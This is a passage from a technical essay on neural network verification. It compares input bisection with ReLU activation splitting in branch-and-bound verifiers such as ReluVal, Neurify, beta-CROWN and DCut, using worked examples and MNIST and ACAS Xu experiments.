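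(64/3,136) × (1/32) = 1/1,568,

which is the same 0.064% as before. Compared with a fully connected layer, each neuron has 49 times fewer inputs, but each pixel also reaches 49 times fewer neurons.

This matters when most of the error comes from one part of the image, because the verifier can concentrate its splits there. Halving all 16 pixels in one square halves the ranges of the 16 neurons that take exactly this square as input and partly narrows those of neighboring neurons, but it produces 65,536 subboxes. If a second, separate square must also be split, the verifier has to repeat the work inside each of those subboxes, which makes more than four billion. Covering the image takes 49 such squares.

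The effect of halving a pixel also becomes less local in later layers. In the same network, the second layer has 32 filters of 4 × 4 positions, again moving in steps of two, and each of its neurons depends on a patch of 10 × 10 pixels. The 100 neurons of the next layer are fully connected and depend on the entire image. If their gaps cause most of the error, the locality of the earlier convolutional layers does little to help the verifier choose which pixel to halve.

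### How much a good choice of pixel can gain

So far the weights have all had the same size. When they differ, the best pixel to halve for a single neuron is the one with the largest absolute weight. A convenient measure is the effective number of inputs,

m = (|w₁| + … + |w_n|) / max |wᵢ|.

Halving the best pixel narrows the neuron's range by a fraction 1/(2m). If all the weights have equal size, m equals n. If one weight is much larger than all the others together, m is close to 1.

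An example between these extremes is a neuron whose 784 weights are independent draws from a normal distribution centered on zero. The largest weight is then typically about four times the average size, and m is about 190 (for 3,072 inputs, about 660). The best single halving narrows the neuron's range by about 0.26%. Halving the 20 pixels with the largest weights narrows it by about 4%, compared with 1.3% when all weights are equal. Choosing pixels by weight clearly helps, but halving 20 of them creates about a million subboxes, and the range on each is still about 96% of its original width.

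The gain shrinks further when one pixel is chosen for many neurons at once. In a layer of 512 neurons with independent random weights, the best pixel for one neuron is usually about average for another. One can calculate m, the effective number of inputs, for the whole layer by adding up the absolute weights from each pixel to the 512 neurons. The largest of these sums is only about 11% above the average, so m is about 710, close to the full 784.

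Trained weights aren't random draws, and neurons that detect similar shapes may depend on the same pixels. A digit classifier may also give little weight to pixels near the edges. If it used only the central 20 × 20 pixels, m could be at most 400. Even then, if the weights on those pixels had equal size, the best halving would tighten the bound by 0.125%. For bisection to help an image neuron as much as it helps one in ACAS Xu, a handful of pixels would have to account for most of its weight.

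A low m also describes only the first split. Suppose one pixel carries half of the total weight and the other 783 share the rest equally, so that m = 2. Halving that pixel's range narrows the output range by 25%. The second halving removes another 12.5% of the original width, the third 6.25%, and so on, but the total can never exceed 50%. Narrowing the output range further requires splitting the other 783 pixels. Keeping m up to date requires multiplying each weight by the current length of its pixel's range.

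### Rules for choosing the pixel

A verifier can't pick the best pixel to halve directly from the weights, because the error in the output bound depends on many neurons in several layers. The rules used for choosing a pixel differ in how much calculation they require before each split.

Choosing the longest edge to halve requires almost no calculation, but the choice doesn't take the network into account. All the edges of an L-infinity ball start out equal, so the early splits are no better on average than random ones.

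ReluVal scores each pixel by its range times a bound on the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with that pixel), and it computes the bounds for all 784 pixels in one backward pass. It assigns a slope of 1 to neurons that are always active, 0 to neurons that are always inactive, and the interval from 0 to 1 to unstable ones, then multiplies these slopes by the weights layer by layer. If every neuron is unstable, the gradient bounds depend only on the weights, so they don't reflect which part of the region the verifier is trying to prove.

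A large gradient also doesn't imply a large relaxation error. Let the margin be

10x₁ + x₂ + ReLU(−x₂) − ReLU(x₂),

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The terms with x₂ always add up to zero, but they cause all the error. The gradient is 10 for x₁ and lies between −1 and 1 for x₂, so the scores are 20 and 2. A verifier that follows the scores alone halves x₁ four times, creating 16 subboxes, before it first touches x₂. None of those four splits improves the worst bound.

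ReluVal would avoid this problem because it never splits an input whose gradient has a known sign. But unstable neurons can make the sign uncertain.

Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, make the same criticism of gradient rules. They add that the gradient bound may be far above any slope the network has, or that the network may reach that bound only in a tiny part of the box. Their alternative uses shadow prices, which linear-programming solvers return with the solution. A shadow price is the rate at which the optimum changes as a constraint moves.

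Halving a coordinate's range moves one face of the box to the center, so the verifier can use the shadow prices to estimate the new limits l′ and u′ of every hidden neuron without solving the linear programs again. The estimate is exact for first-layer neurons, where the shadow price of a face is the absolute weight of the corresponding input, and an extrapolation for later layers. For each coordinate, the verifier then adds up −u′l′ over the neurons that would still be unstable, and it halves the coordinate with the smallest sum. This product is the numerator of the relaxation gap, which is the source of the error.

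Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared their rule with the gradient rule on ten ACAS Xu properties. Their rule produced fewer boxes for eight of them. For one property, it reduced the number of boxes from 464 to 164 and took 36% of the gradient rule's time, but for another it increased the number from 95 to 245. They didn't test the rule on images.

The shadow prices take almost no extra computation, but only if the verifier has already solved two linear programs for each hidden neuron. In the larger MNIST network of Bunel and colleagues, interval arithmetic gives exact limits for the first layer, which leaves 1,668 neurons and 3,336 linear programs. They report that each program takes more than two seconds on a network of this size. At two seconds each, one box would take almost two hours. This estimate is rough because the programs for the second layer are smaller than the full one, but Bunel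 and colleagues also consider the computation infeasible for networks with large convolutional layers.

The look-ahead rule tries every possible split and compares quick bounds on the worse halves, which estimates how much each split would tighten the output bound. Each choice of split takes 10 trial bounds for an ACAS Xu network, 1,568 for an MNIST image and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. Following a single branch to a depth of 100 on MNIST therefore takes 156,800 trial bounds.

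The verifier also has to recompute the limits for the hidden neurons in every trial. The quick bound consists of a linear function of the inputs and a penalty for the relaxation gaps. If the verifier kept the old limits, the function's coefficients and the penalty would stay the same, so the worse half would show no improvement for any pixel, as in the linear example at the start, and all 784 choices would tie.

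| Rule | What the verifier compares | Work for one choice on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Longest edge | Lengths of the input ranges | 784 comparisons |
| Gradient | Gradient bound times range | One backward pass for all pixels |
| Shadow prices | Estimated limits of the hidden neurons | Little, after two linear programs per hidden neuron |
| Look-ahead | Quick bounds on the worse halves | 1,568 trial bounds |

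### Measurements

When a network has few inputs, it is well worth choosing carefully which one to halve. On 20 ACAS Xu properties, Bunel and colleagues found that the look-ahead rule produced about a tenth as many subboxes as halving the longest edge. The verifier spent an average of 1.81 seconds on each subbox with look-ahead and 2.11 seconds without it, so computing the trial bounds added no noticeable time.

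Bunel and colleagues also measured how the lower bound improves as a box shrinks, again only for small networks. One was an ACAS Xu network, and the other had six inputs and predicted whether two vehicles would collide. They repeatedly shrank a box around the input with the lowest output and computed the bound each time. The bound rose more when they rebuilt the whole relaxation for the smaller box than when they changed only the input limits, and the difference was larger for the deeper ACAS Xu network. This agrees with the calculations above, in which the gain comes from tighter limits on the hidden neurons. But they shrank the whole box at once, so their curves don't show the effect of halving one input.

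There appears to be no published measurement of how much a single input split raises the bound for an image classifier. The percentages for MNIST and CIFAR-10 in this section come from calculations with idealized weights. The look-ahead rule produces data that could fill this gap, since it estimates the bound for both halves of all 784 possible splits each time it chooses a pixel. Bunel and colleagues report how many properties the resulting verifier solves, but not these bounds, so it is unclear how much of the gain in a trained image classifier comes from a few pixels.

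## Why splitting on an activation tightens the bound more

If a first-layer neuron has 784 equal weights and its input z runs from −1 to 1, halving one pixel's range shrinks the gap in the neuron's triangle relaxation from 0.5 to 0.4997. Splitting on the neuron's activation shrinks the gap to zero, because the neuron outputs exactly 0 in the part where z ≤ 0 and exactly z in the part where z ≥ 0.

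### What one split changes

The split can also stabilize some neurons in later layers. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has the input ReLU(z) − 0.3. Before the split, this input can range from −0.3 to 0.7, so the neuron is unstable. In the part with z ≤ 0, the input equals −0.3, so the neuron is inactive and the verifier never has to split on it there. In the part with z ≥ 0, the neuron remains unstable.

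The split can also narrow the ranges of other neurons in the same layer, because they take the same pixels as input. The assumption z ≥ 0 excludes half of the box, and how much this narrows another neuron's range depends on how similar the two neurons' weights are. Suppose the second neuron's weights have the same size as the first's, and the same sign on a fraction p ≥ ½ of the pixels. Before the split, its range is also −1 to 1. In the part with z ≥ 0, its lower limit rises to −2(1 − p), and in the other part its upper limit falls to 2(1 − p).

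If all the signs agree, the second neuron becomes stable. If three-quarters agree, its gap falls from 0.5 to 0.33 in both parts. If only half agree, as expected for two unrelated neurons, its range doesn't change. An activation split therefore tightens the bounds a lot for one neuron, somewhat for neurons that resemble it, and has almost no effect on the rest of its layer. Halving a pixel's range slightly tightens the bounds for every neuron in a fully connected layer.

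Neurify encloses the output of each unstable neuron between two parallel lines, u·z/(u − l) and u(z − l)/(u − l). This is looser than the triangle, but it lets Neurify bound the margin by a linear function of the pixels alone. If that bound is too low, Neurify picks an unstable neuron with a large influence on the output, measured by a gradient bound, and sets up two linear programs, one for each sign of the neuron's pre-activation. Each searches the box for an input that is consistent with that sign and has a negative margin bound.

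If neither program has a solution, the property holds. Otherwise Neurify continues with the usual branch-and-bound loop.

### An example with two neurons

A small network constructed for this comparison shows how large the difference between the two splits can be. Let s be the mean of n inputs, each between −1 and 1, and let the network compute

y = −2·ReLU(s) + ReLU(2s).

The two terms always cancel, so y is 0 for every input. The claim to prove is y > −0.1.

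The triangle relaxation allows the first neuron to rise to its upper line, (s + 1)/2, and the second to fall to max(0, 2s). The relaxed output can therefore be as low as −(s + 1) + max(0, 2s). This expression is smallest at s = 0, where it gives a lower bound of −1, which is far too low for a proof.

Splitting on the first neuron gives two subproblems. If s ≤ 0, the first term is 0 and the second is never negative, so y ≥ 0. If s ≥ 0, the first term is −2s and the second is at least 2s, so y ≥ 0. Together, these two cases prove the claim for any number of inputs.

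With input bisection, s runs from some l to some u in each subbox, and the same calculation gives a lower bound of −2 times the relaxation gap. The gap must therefore fall below 0.05. As in the earlier network that averages its inputs, the gap after k halvings (with k < n) is at least

(1 − k/n)/(2 − k/n).

This is below 0.05 only if k/n exceeds 0.947. For n = 784, every branch needs at least 743 halvings before its subbox can be proved, so the verifier needs at least 2^743 subboxes, more than 10^223.

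For n = 5, the same argument gives a minimum of five halvings and 32 subboxes, and the real number is higher. Cutting each of the five ranges into 16 equal pieces is enough, because it reduces the gap to 0.031 or less. That makes about a million subboxes, which a computer can handle.

Several features of the example favor activation splitting:

- All pixels have the same weight, so no choice of pixel is better than another.
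- The range of s is centered on zero, where bisection does worst.
- Both neurons change sign at the same place, so one split makes both of them linear.

Splitting on an activation can also have no advantage over halving an input range. In the earlier network that computes −(|x₁| + … + |x_n|), each neuron depends on a single input, so splitting on a neuron is the same as halving that input's range at zero. With interval arithmetic, both methods therefore need 2^n parts.

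### How the bound uses the assumed sign

To benefit fully from a split, the verifier must do more than replace one ReLU with a straight line. Suppose it splits the example on the second neuron instead of the first. Where 2s ≤ 0, the second term is 0 and y = −2·ReLU(s). The bound then depends on how else the verifier uses the assumption that 2s ≤ 0.

| Use of the assumption 2s ≤ 0 | Lower bound on y |
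|---|---|
| Replace the second ReLU by 0 and ignore the assumption otherwise | −2 |
| Also require s ≤ 0, but keep the first neuron's old limits | −1 |
| Also recompute the first neuron's limits | 0 |

In the first row, the relaxed problem still allows s = 1, so the bound is worse than it was before the split. In the second row, the first neuron keeps its old triangle, and the bound is no better than before. Only the bound in the third row proves the claim. The part with 2s ≥ 0 gives the same three bounds.

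Adding the assumed sign to a linear program is simple, but solving the program is slow because linear-programming solvers are hard to run in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs). Bound-propagation methods such as CROWN are much faster. CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each unstable ReLU with a linear upper or lower bound, until it has a linear function of the pixels that bounds the margin from below. The interval formula for a single neuron then gives the minimum of that function over the whole ball, but it cannot take into account a condition such as z ≥ 0.

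*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds the condition with a Lagrange multiplier β, which the program can set to any nonnegative number. For the assumption z ≥ 0, the method subtracts βz from the expression for the margin. This never raises the expression where z ≥ 0, so the new expression's minimum over the whole box is still a valid lower bound for that part of the box. For the assumption z ≤ 0, the method adds βz instead.

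For example, let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, let the linear bound be x₁ + 2x₂, and let the assumption be x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Without the assumption, the minimum is −3. Subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) changes the coefficients to 1 − β and 2 − β, so the minimum over the box becomes

−|1 − β| − |2 − β|.

With β = 1 this is −1, which is the true minimum in that part, at the input (1, −1).

Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop optimizing β at any time. In the experiments, it took 20 gradient steps. Wang and colleagues prove that, with the hidden neurons' limits fixed, the best multipliers and the best slopes for the lower lines together give exactly the linear program's bound. For several of the networks they tested, the GPU processed 1,024 parts at once.

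The method can also recompute the limits of all hidden neurons after each split, with separate multipliers for these calculations. Wang and colleagues found that this took too much computation for their networks, so they compute the limits once at the start and then update only those of the neurons they split on. This is the second row of the table, and it loses some of the improvement in other neurons. They report that the looser bounds are worth it for most networks because the verifier can examine many more parts in the same time.

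To measure what the sign constraints contribute, they switched off the multipliers in their code to imitate an earlier verifier. On 200 images from each of seven test cases, this lowered the share of images verified in six cases and left it unchanged in one. For an MNIST network with ε = 0.3, using the multipliers raised the share from 66% to 70.5% and cut the average time per image from 49 to 21 seconds. The share rose most for a CIFAR-10 network with ε = 2/255, from 33% to 41.5%.

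(The paper's introductory illustration is less convincing. It pairs a neuron whose input is x + y with the assumption x − y ≥ 0, where x and y lie between −1 and 1. The signs of the weights agree on exactly half of the inputs, so the neuron's range is −2 to 2 with or without the assumption.)

Ignoring the assumptions can also prevent a verifier from ever finishing. In the two-neuron example, one part assumes s ≥ 0 for the first neuron and 2s ≤ 0 for the second. Both neurons are linear in this part, and the output y is −2s. Only inputs with s = 0 satisfy both assumptions, so y is 0 there. A method that ignores the assumptions minimizes −2s over the whole box and gets −2, and it has no unstable neuron left to split on. Adding the multiplier term β·2s with β = 1 cancels the −2s and gives the correct bound of 0.

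If no input satisfies the assumptions, the multipliers can raise the bound without limit, and the verifier prunes the part as soon as the bound is positive. Earlier verifiers based on CROWN had to call a linear-programming solver to detect such cases.

### Cutting the box along a tilted plane

The input to a first-layer neuron's activation function is a linear function of the pixels, w·x + b. An activation split cuts the box along the hyperplane where this function equals zero, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. The cut depends on every pixel with a non-zero weight, often all 784 for a fully connected MNIST network, whereas input bisection can only cut at right angles to one axis.

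Halving pixel ranges a finite number of times cannot reproduce the plane if it passes through the interior of the box and involves at least two pixels. Some subboxes always lie across the plane, and the neuron remains unstable in them. For neurons in later layers, the boundary is usually bent because their inputs are only piecewise linear in the pixels.

Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, use these planes to split the input space itself. They illustrate the idea with a network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Consider a subbox that contains the corner (1, 1) and has edges of length p and q. The triangle relaxation gives it an upper bound of

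1 + pq/(p + q),

which is above 1 however small the edges are, so bisection never finishes. Cutting along the line x₁ = x₂ gives two parts. The output is x₂ in one and x₁ in the other, and neither can exceed 1.

This example is somewhat unfair to bisection. The claimed bound equals the network's maximum output, and bisection could prove the slightly looser claim that the output stays below 1.01. The output also never decreases when either input rises, so a check for constant gradient signs like ReluVal's could settle the query by evaluating the network at (1, 1), provided the check allows slopes of zero.

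Their tool, DCut, changes the coordinates of the input space so that one new coordinate is proportional to the chosen neuron's input. This turns the tilted cut into an ordinary cut across one axis. DCut then finds the range of each new coordinate with linear programs that include only the inputs and the cuts made so far, not the whole network. With these ranges, it runs a bound-propagation method similar to Neurify's.

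The box in the new coordinates can be larger than the part it has to cover, so the first pass in the example gives an upper bound of 1.5. DCut then repeats the calculation in the original coordinates, still treating the neuron as linear, and gets the required bound of 1.

For later neurons, DCut has only a lower and an upper linear function bounding the neuron's input, so a split produces up to three parts. The neuron is active where the lower function is non-negative and inactive where the upper one is non-positive. In the third part, the sign of the neuron's input is still undecided, so Hjort and Rezine don't guarantee that the procedure terminates.

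Hjort and Rezine tested DCut only on the five-input ACAS Xu networks. It needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53% of the instances. In one of them, DCut finished with 64 verified subproblems and ReluVal with 33,000. In a harder one, the numbers were 17,532 and 621,592. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of the instances, which they attribute to the time needed to solve the linear programs.

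The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the tilted cuts. Some of the reduction may come from Neurify's relaxation, which DCut uses and which is tighter than ReluVal's. The linear programs would be a greater problem on images, because finding the lower and upper limits of every new coordinate takes ten linear programs per part with five inputs, but 1,568 with the 784 inputs of an MNIST image.

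### The worst case and when it ends

Splitting on all m unstable neurons gives an exact result but produces up to 2^m parts, and sometimes the verifier needs all of them. For example, suppose a network divides an MNIST image into 49 squares of 16 pixels, applies a copy of the two-neuron network to each square, and adds up the outputs. The sum is always 0, but each copy lowers the triangle bound by 1, so the bound is −49. Splitting in one square does not tighten the bound for any other. To prove that the sum is above −0.1, the verifier has to split all 49 copies on every branch, which produces 2^49 parts, or about 5.6 × 10^14, and would take almost 18 years at a million parts per second. Input bisection is far worse, because it needs at least 16 halvings per square on every branch, and therefore at least 2^784 subboxes for the whole image.

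Many of the 2^m parts may be empty if the network has few inputs. For example, 50 neurons have about 10^15 possible sign patterns, but 50 planes divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions. With 50 or more inputs, all the patterns can occur.

For ReLU networks, activation splitting is guaranteed to finish only if the bounding method uses the assumed signs. This guarantee does not extend to smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid or tanh, because fixing the sign of the neuron's input still leaves a curve on either side of zero, which no straight line matches exactly. The verifier can keep dividing the neuron's range, and on small ranges each halving cuts the error of a straight-line bound to roughly a quarter, but the error never reaches zero. Wang and colleagues note that completeness is difficult to guarantee for such networks. As with input bisection, a claim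 that holds with zero margin can keep the verifier running forever.

### How many neurons are unstable

The benefit of a single split falls as the number of unstable neurons rises. Let E again be the distance between the original lower bound and the true minimum. If the verifier has to split on all m neurons along the path to the input with the lowest output, the total gain is E and the average gain per split is E/m. That average is 2% of E for the 49 squares and 0.1% for 1,024 unstable neurons, which is no better than the limit of 0.13% for halving 784 pixels once each. The advantage of activation splitting on large networks therefore depends on finding a few neurons that cause most of the error.

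Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*. They explain that splitting works well on smaller networks with relatively few unstable neurons, but less well on larger networks or networks not trained to be easy to verify. Their verifier adds constraints that link the outputs of several neurons, which tightens the bound before any splitting. In the two-neuron example, the constraint that the second output is twice the first would prove the claim without a split.

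The number of unstable neurons also depends on ε. A first-layer neuron is unstable if the size of its input at the center of the ball, |w·a + b|, is smaller than ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Increasing ε can therefore add unstable neurons to the first layer but can't remove any, and it also widens the input ranges of later layers.

For a rough estimate, suppose each first-layer neuron's 784 weights are independent draws from a normal distribution centered on zero, its constant is zero, and the pixel values have a root mean square of one third. About 21% of these neurons are then unstable at ε = 1/255, about 50% at ε = 0.01, and more than 99.9% at ε = 0.05. In this model, the sum of a neuron's absolute weights grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while its typical value at the center grows only with the square root of that number. More inputs therefore make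 activation splitting harder too, but only indirectly, by increasing the number of unstable neurons at the same ε.

Trained networks can behave quite differently. Wang and colleagues state that in most networks only a small proportion of the neurons are unstable for a given input region, but they don't give counts for their test queries, and neither does the β-CROWN paper. The total number of ReLUs gives an upper limit. Neurify's test networks included the following:

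| Network | Inputs (n) | ReLUs (upper limit on m) |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 |
| MNIST, two layers of 24 neurons | 784 | 48 |
| MNIST, two layers of 50 neurons | 784 | 100 |
| MNIST, two layers of 512 neurons | 784 | 1,024 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 784 | 4,804 |
| DAVE, a self-driving car network | 30,000 | 10,276 |

For the smallest MNIST network, splitting on activations produces at most 2^48 parts, far fewer than the 2^784 subboxes from halving every pixel once. For the two largest MNIST networks, the upper limit on m is greater than n, so the worst-case totals alone do not favor activation splitting. But the actual number of unstable neurons may be much lower, and the verifier may not have to split on all of them.

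The results for β-CROWN suggest that a verifier often doesn't have to split on every unstable neuron. With its better rule for choosing neurons, the verifier settled all 100 queries on one CIFAR-10 network with an average of 41 branches. On another network it averaged about 208,000 branches and ran out of time on 3% of the queries. Even 208,000 is fewer than the 262,144 parts of a full tree over just 18 neurons. Wang and colleagues add that, in most real cases, the verifier either finishes or runs out of time before splitting on every unstable neuron.

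## MNIST experiments that compare the two splits

The cleanest test would run one program twice on the same trained classifier, with the same images, bounding method and time limit, and change only what the program splits on. The published MNIST experiments all change something else as well, so differences in their results may not come from the split alone. The earliest experiments, from 2018 to 2020, ran on CPUs without a graphics card, which limited how many parts a verifier could examine. Faster hardware would have helped bisection very little, because a machine a thousand times faster can complete a full tree only about ten levels deeper, enough to halve ten more of the 784 pixels.

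### ReluVal's test in 2018

Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on a fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons and 98.28% test accuracy. They picked 1,000 test images at random and let every pixel vary by up to ε brightness steps, where one step is 1/255. On a server with 16 processor cores, ReluVal proved 956 images robust at ε = 1 and 721 at ε = 2. As ε rose to 5, the share of images proved robust dropped quickly towards zero and more runs timed out.

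The paper's introduction gives a figure for ReluVal that looks much better, 39.4% of 5,000 images for ε up to 5. The two accounts agree if the 5,000 are really 1,000 images at five values of ε. In that case ReluVal found 1,970 proofs, of which 1,677 came from ε = 1 and ε = 2, leaving 293 for the other three values. Larger balls are harder to verify, so at most a third of these 293 proofs, or 97, can belong to ε = 5, which is less than 10% of the images.

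This test didn't include activation splitting, so it shows roughly where bisection stopped working on this network, but not whether another split would have done better. How much bisection contributed at ε = 1 is also unclear, because Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 956 proofs needed a split. ReluVal's first bound may have been enough for most of them.

### Neurify and the variant that kept bisection

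Neurify supplied the missing rival in the same year. Wang and colleagues tested it on three fully connected MNIST networks, with two hidden layers of 24, 50 or 512 neurons each, using a server with eight processor cores. In one comparison, with 50 images and 20 minutes per query, ReluVal always timed out once ε reached 5. In separate runs of up to an hour on 100 images, Neurify proved some queries and refuted others by finding a counterexample:

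| Hidden layers | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 24, proved | 85 | 73 | 71 | 34 | 4 |
| 2 × 24, refuted | 15 | 27 | 29 | 66 | 96 |
| 2 × 50, proved | 100 | 89 | 68 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 × 50, refuted | 0 | 11 | 26 | 74 | 83 |
| 2 × 512, proved | 96 | 87 | 79 | 33 | 27 |
| 2 × 512, refuted | 0 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 23 |

The largest network has the same layer sizes as the one in the ReluVal test and almost the same accuracy, 98.27%. At ε = 5, Neurify proved 79% of the images robust, while ReluVal had proved less than 10%. The two tests probably used different images and may have had different time limits, since Wang and colleagues don't give one for ReluVal's MNIST test, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

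However, Neurify changed the bounds as well as the split. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues built a middle variant, ReluVal+SLR, which keeps input bisection but uses Neurify's bounds. (SLR stands for symbolic linear relaxation, Neurify's pair of parallel lines.)

| | Split | Bounds | Linear-program solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | input ranges | ReluVal's | no |
| ReluVal+SLR | input ranges | Neurify's | no |
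| Neurify | activations | Neurify's | yes |

They ran all three on 100 images per network, with ε from 1 to 10 and 600 seconds per query. The better bounds removed about 60% more of the error than ReluVal's own, but ReluVal settled only 15% more cases on average with them. In a separate measurement on the same three networks, the new output ranges were about half as wide as those from naive interval arithmetic. Bisection needs at least 784 halvings on every branch to halve the output range of a linear network that gives every pixel equal weight.

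Wang and colleagues report that Neurify verified "up to 65% more cases on average compared to ReluVal". It is unclear whether the baseline is the original ReluVal or the middle variant, and how the figure can be both a maximum and an average. (It may be the average for the network on which Neurify gained most.) Subtracting 15 from 65 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the split. The results for ReluVal+SLR are clearer evidence. It had better bounds but still bisected input ranges, and it usually timed out when ε was large.

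Even the comparison between ReluVal+SLR and Neurify doesn't completely isolate the effect of the split, because Neurify also calls a linear-program solver. This is partly a requirement of activation splitting, since the verifier needs some way to use the assumed signs. But the solver also supplies candidate counterexamples for Neurify to test.

The experiments count a query as settled whether Neurify proves it or refutes it. In the hour-long runs at ε = 10, it refuted 66 of the 100 queries it settled on the smallest network and 74 of the 83 on the middle one. The lower bounds on the number of subboxes apply only to true properties, so some of Neurify's advantage on these two networks may come from a better search for counterexamples. Wang and colleagues also tried Carlini and Wagner's well-known gradient-based attack, from 20 random starting points, on 60 queries that Neurify had refuted.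 The attack found counterexamples for only 47% of them.

On the largest network, proofs outnumbered refutations at every ε up to 15, so this objection has less force there.

A further experiment holds the bounds fixed and measures activation splitting against no splitting at all. On a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, Wang and colleagues counted how many of 100 images remained undecided:

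| ε | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurify's bounds alone | 0 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 58 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| With activation splitting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 12 | 90 | 80 | 45 |

At ε = 5, splitting settled 46 more images, and nearly all the settled cases at this ε were proofs. At ε = 25 it settled 55 more, but all of these were refutations. Neurify proved just one image robust at ε = 10 and none at 15 or 25. Activation splitting extended the range of ε that Neurify could handle on this network, but it too largely stopped producing proofs before the radius reached 10 brightness steps. The experiment did not include input bisection on this network, so it does not show how much sooner bisection would have failed.

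### Bunel and colleagues' comparison in 2020

Bunel and colleagues compared a wider range of verifiers on two MNIST networks, each with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The full-size network has 4,804 ReLUs, and the reduced one has 1,226. They trained both with a method by Wong and Kolter that makes a classifier more robust, so they could test much larger changes to the image than those in Neurify's experiments. They ran 1,200 queries on the reduced network, with ε from 0.11 to 0.14 (about 28 to 36 brightness steps), and 1,000 on the full-size one, with ε from 0.14 to 0.175 (about 36 to 45 steps). Each verifier had a single core of a desktop processor, 20 GB of memory and at most an hour per query.

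Their input-splitting method, BaBSB, uses the look-ahead rule, which tries out every possible split before choosing one. Their activation-splitting method, BaBSR, applies the same idea to neurons but estimates the improvement without trying each split separately. It makes one backward pass through the network, which gives every unstable neuron a coefficient ν. This is positive if a higher output from the neuron would lower the margin. Let b be the constant in the neuron's weighted sum, r = u/(u − l) the slope of its upper line, and g = −ul/(u − l) its relaxation gap. The neuron's score is then

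|min(r·ν·b, (r − 1)·ν·b) + g·max(ν, 0)|,

and BaBSR splits on the neuron with the highest score.

The term with g is how much the neuron's gap lowers the quick bound. A split removes this loss in both parts. The other term is the change in the contribution of the constant b, which enters the bound with slope r before the split, and with slope 0 in one part and 1 in the other afterwards. Taking the minimum selects the part where this change is less favorable.

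In the two-neuron network from the previous section, y = −2·ReLU(s) + ReLU(2s), both constants are zero. The first neuron has a gap of g = 0.5 and ν = 2, so its BaBSR score is 1. The second neuron has a larger gap, g = 1, but raising its output raises the margin, so ν is negative and the score is 0. BaBSR therefore splits on the first neuron, and this one split proves the claim.

The score is only an estimate, because it ignores how the split changes the rest of the network. Bunel and colleagues also found in practice that it sometimes works badly. They avoid splitting on the sparsest convolutional layer as long as other neurons have useful scores. When all the scores are close to zero, they use other rules, such as choosing at random. But a single backward pass scores every neuron, whereas BaBSB needs 1,568 trial bounds to choose one pixel.

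The baseline was MIPplanet, which gives the whole problem to the commercial solver Gurobi as a mixed-integer linear program. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable that is 0 if the neuron is inactive and 1 if it is active.

Before the hour-long runs, Bunel and colleagues screened the methods on easy queries, those that MIPplanet could solve within 100 seconds. The other methods had the same time limit, and only those that did about as well as MIPplanet were run on the full set.

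| Method | Splits on | Result of the screening |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | activations | better than MIPplanet |
| ERAN | activations | similar to MIPplanet |
| BaBSB | input ranges | solved some queries, but far fewer than MIPplanet |
| Planet | activations | solved none |
| reluBaB | activations | solved none |
| Reluplex | activations | solved none |
| Neurify | activations | solved none |

ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, also solves a mixed-integer program in its complete mode. When a solver such as Gurobi branches on a 0-or-1 variable, it fixes the state of one ReLU, which amounts to activation splitting. The pixels are continuous variables, so the solver never branches on them. All three methods in the final comparison therefore split on activations in some form.

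The screening favored MIPplanet because it included only queries that MIPplanet could solve quickly, so it could not show whether another method does better on other queries. Bunel and colleagues also never ran BaBSB for a full hour. A longer run might have solved more queries, although the growth in the number of subboxes makes a large improvement unlikely.

In the hour-long runs, BaBSR did best overall. On the full-size network, it clearly outperformed MIPplanet in proving true properties and in finding counterexamples. On the reduced network, it was much faster on easy queries, but MIPplanet caught up as the queries became harder and solved slightly more of the hardest ones. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's scores become unreliable after many splits. This weakness doesn't show on the full-size network because each linear program takes so much longer there that BaBSR makes at most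 a tenth as many splits in an hour. ERAN did worse than the other two on the reduced network but beat MIPplanet on the full-size one.

### Why four activation-splitting methods solved nothing

Methods that split on activations had both the best and the worst results in this comparison, so the kind of split was not all that mattered. Planet, reluBaB, Reluplex and Neurify all split on activations and solved no queries, while BaBSB, which splits input ranges, solved some.

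The time reluBaB takes to compute each bound is probably enough to explain its result. It uses linear programs to compute limits for all the hidden neurons, and repeats this for every part. In the reduced network, 442 neurons lie beyond the first hidden layer, so each part takes 884 programs. Bunel and colleagues report 0.17 seconds per program on this network. At that rate, one part would take 150 seconds, which is more than the time limit. The real figure is lower because programs for early layers are smaller, but reluBaB is unlikely to have got beyond the first few parts.

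BaBSR uses much looser limits. It takes the better of interval arithmetic and the quick bounds, then solves one linear program for the margin. It can therefore process nearly 600 parts in 100 seconds on the reduced network, enough for a full tree eight splits deep. If all eight splits were on pixels, each branch would have halved 8 of the 784 input ranges. For a neuron with equal weights and a centered range, this reduces the relaxation gap by about half a percent. Splitting eight well-chosen neurons can do much more, though a bad choice of neurons may achieve nothing.

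Bunel and colleagues attribute the failure of Planet and Reluplex to how the two programs choose which neuron to split. Both programs also use fairly loose bounds. Planet has no rule for deciding which neuron to split first. Reluplex prioritizes neurons whose constraints it has often had to repair, which aren't necessarily the ones that loosen the bound most. The two programs also used the free linear-programming solver GLPK, while Bunel and colleagues' own methods used Gurobi, which may be faster.

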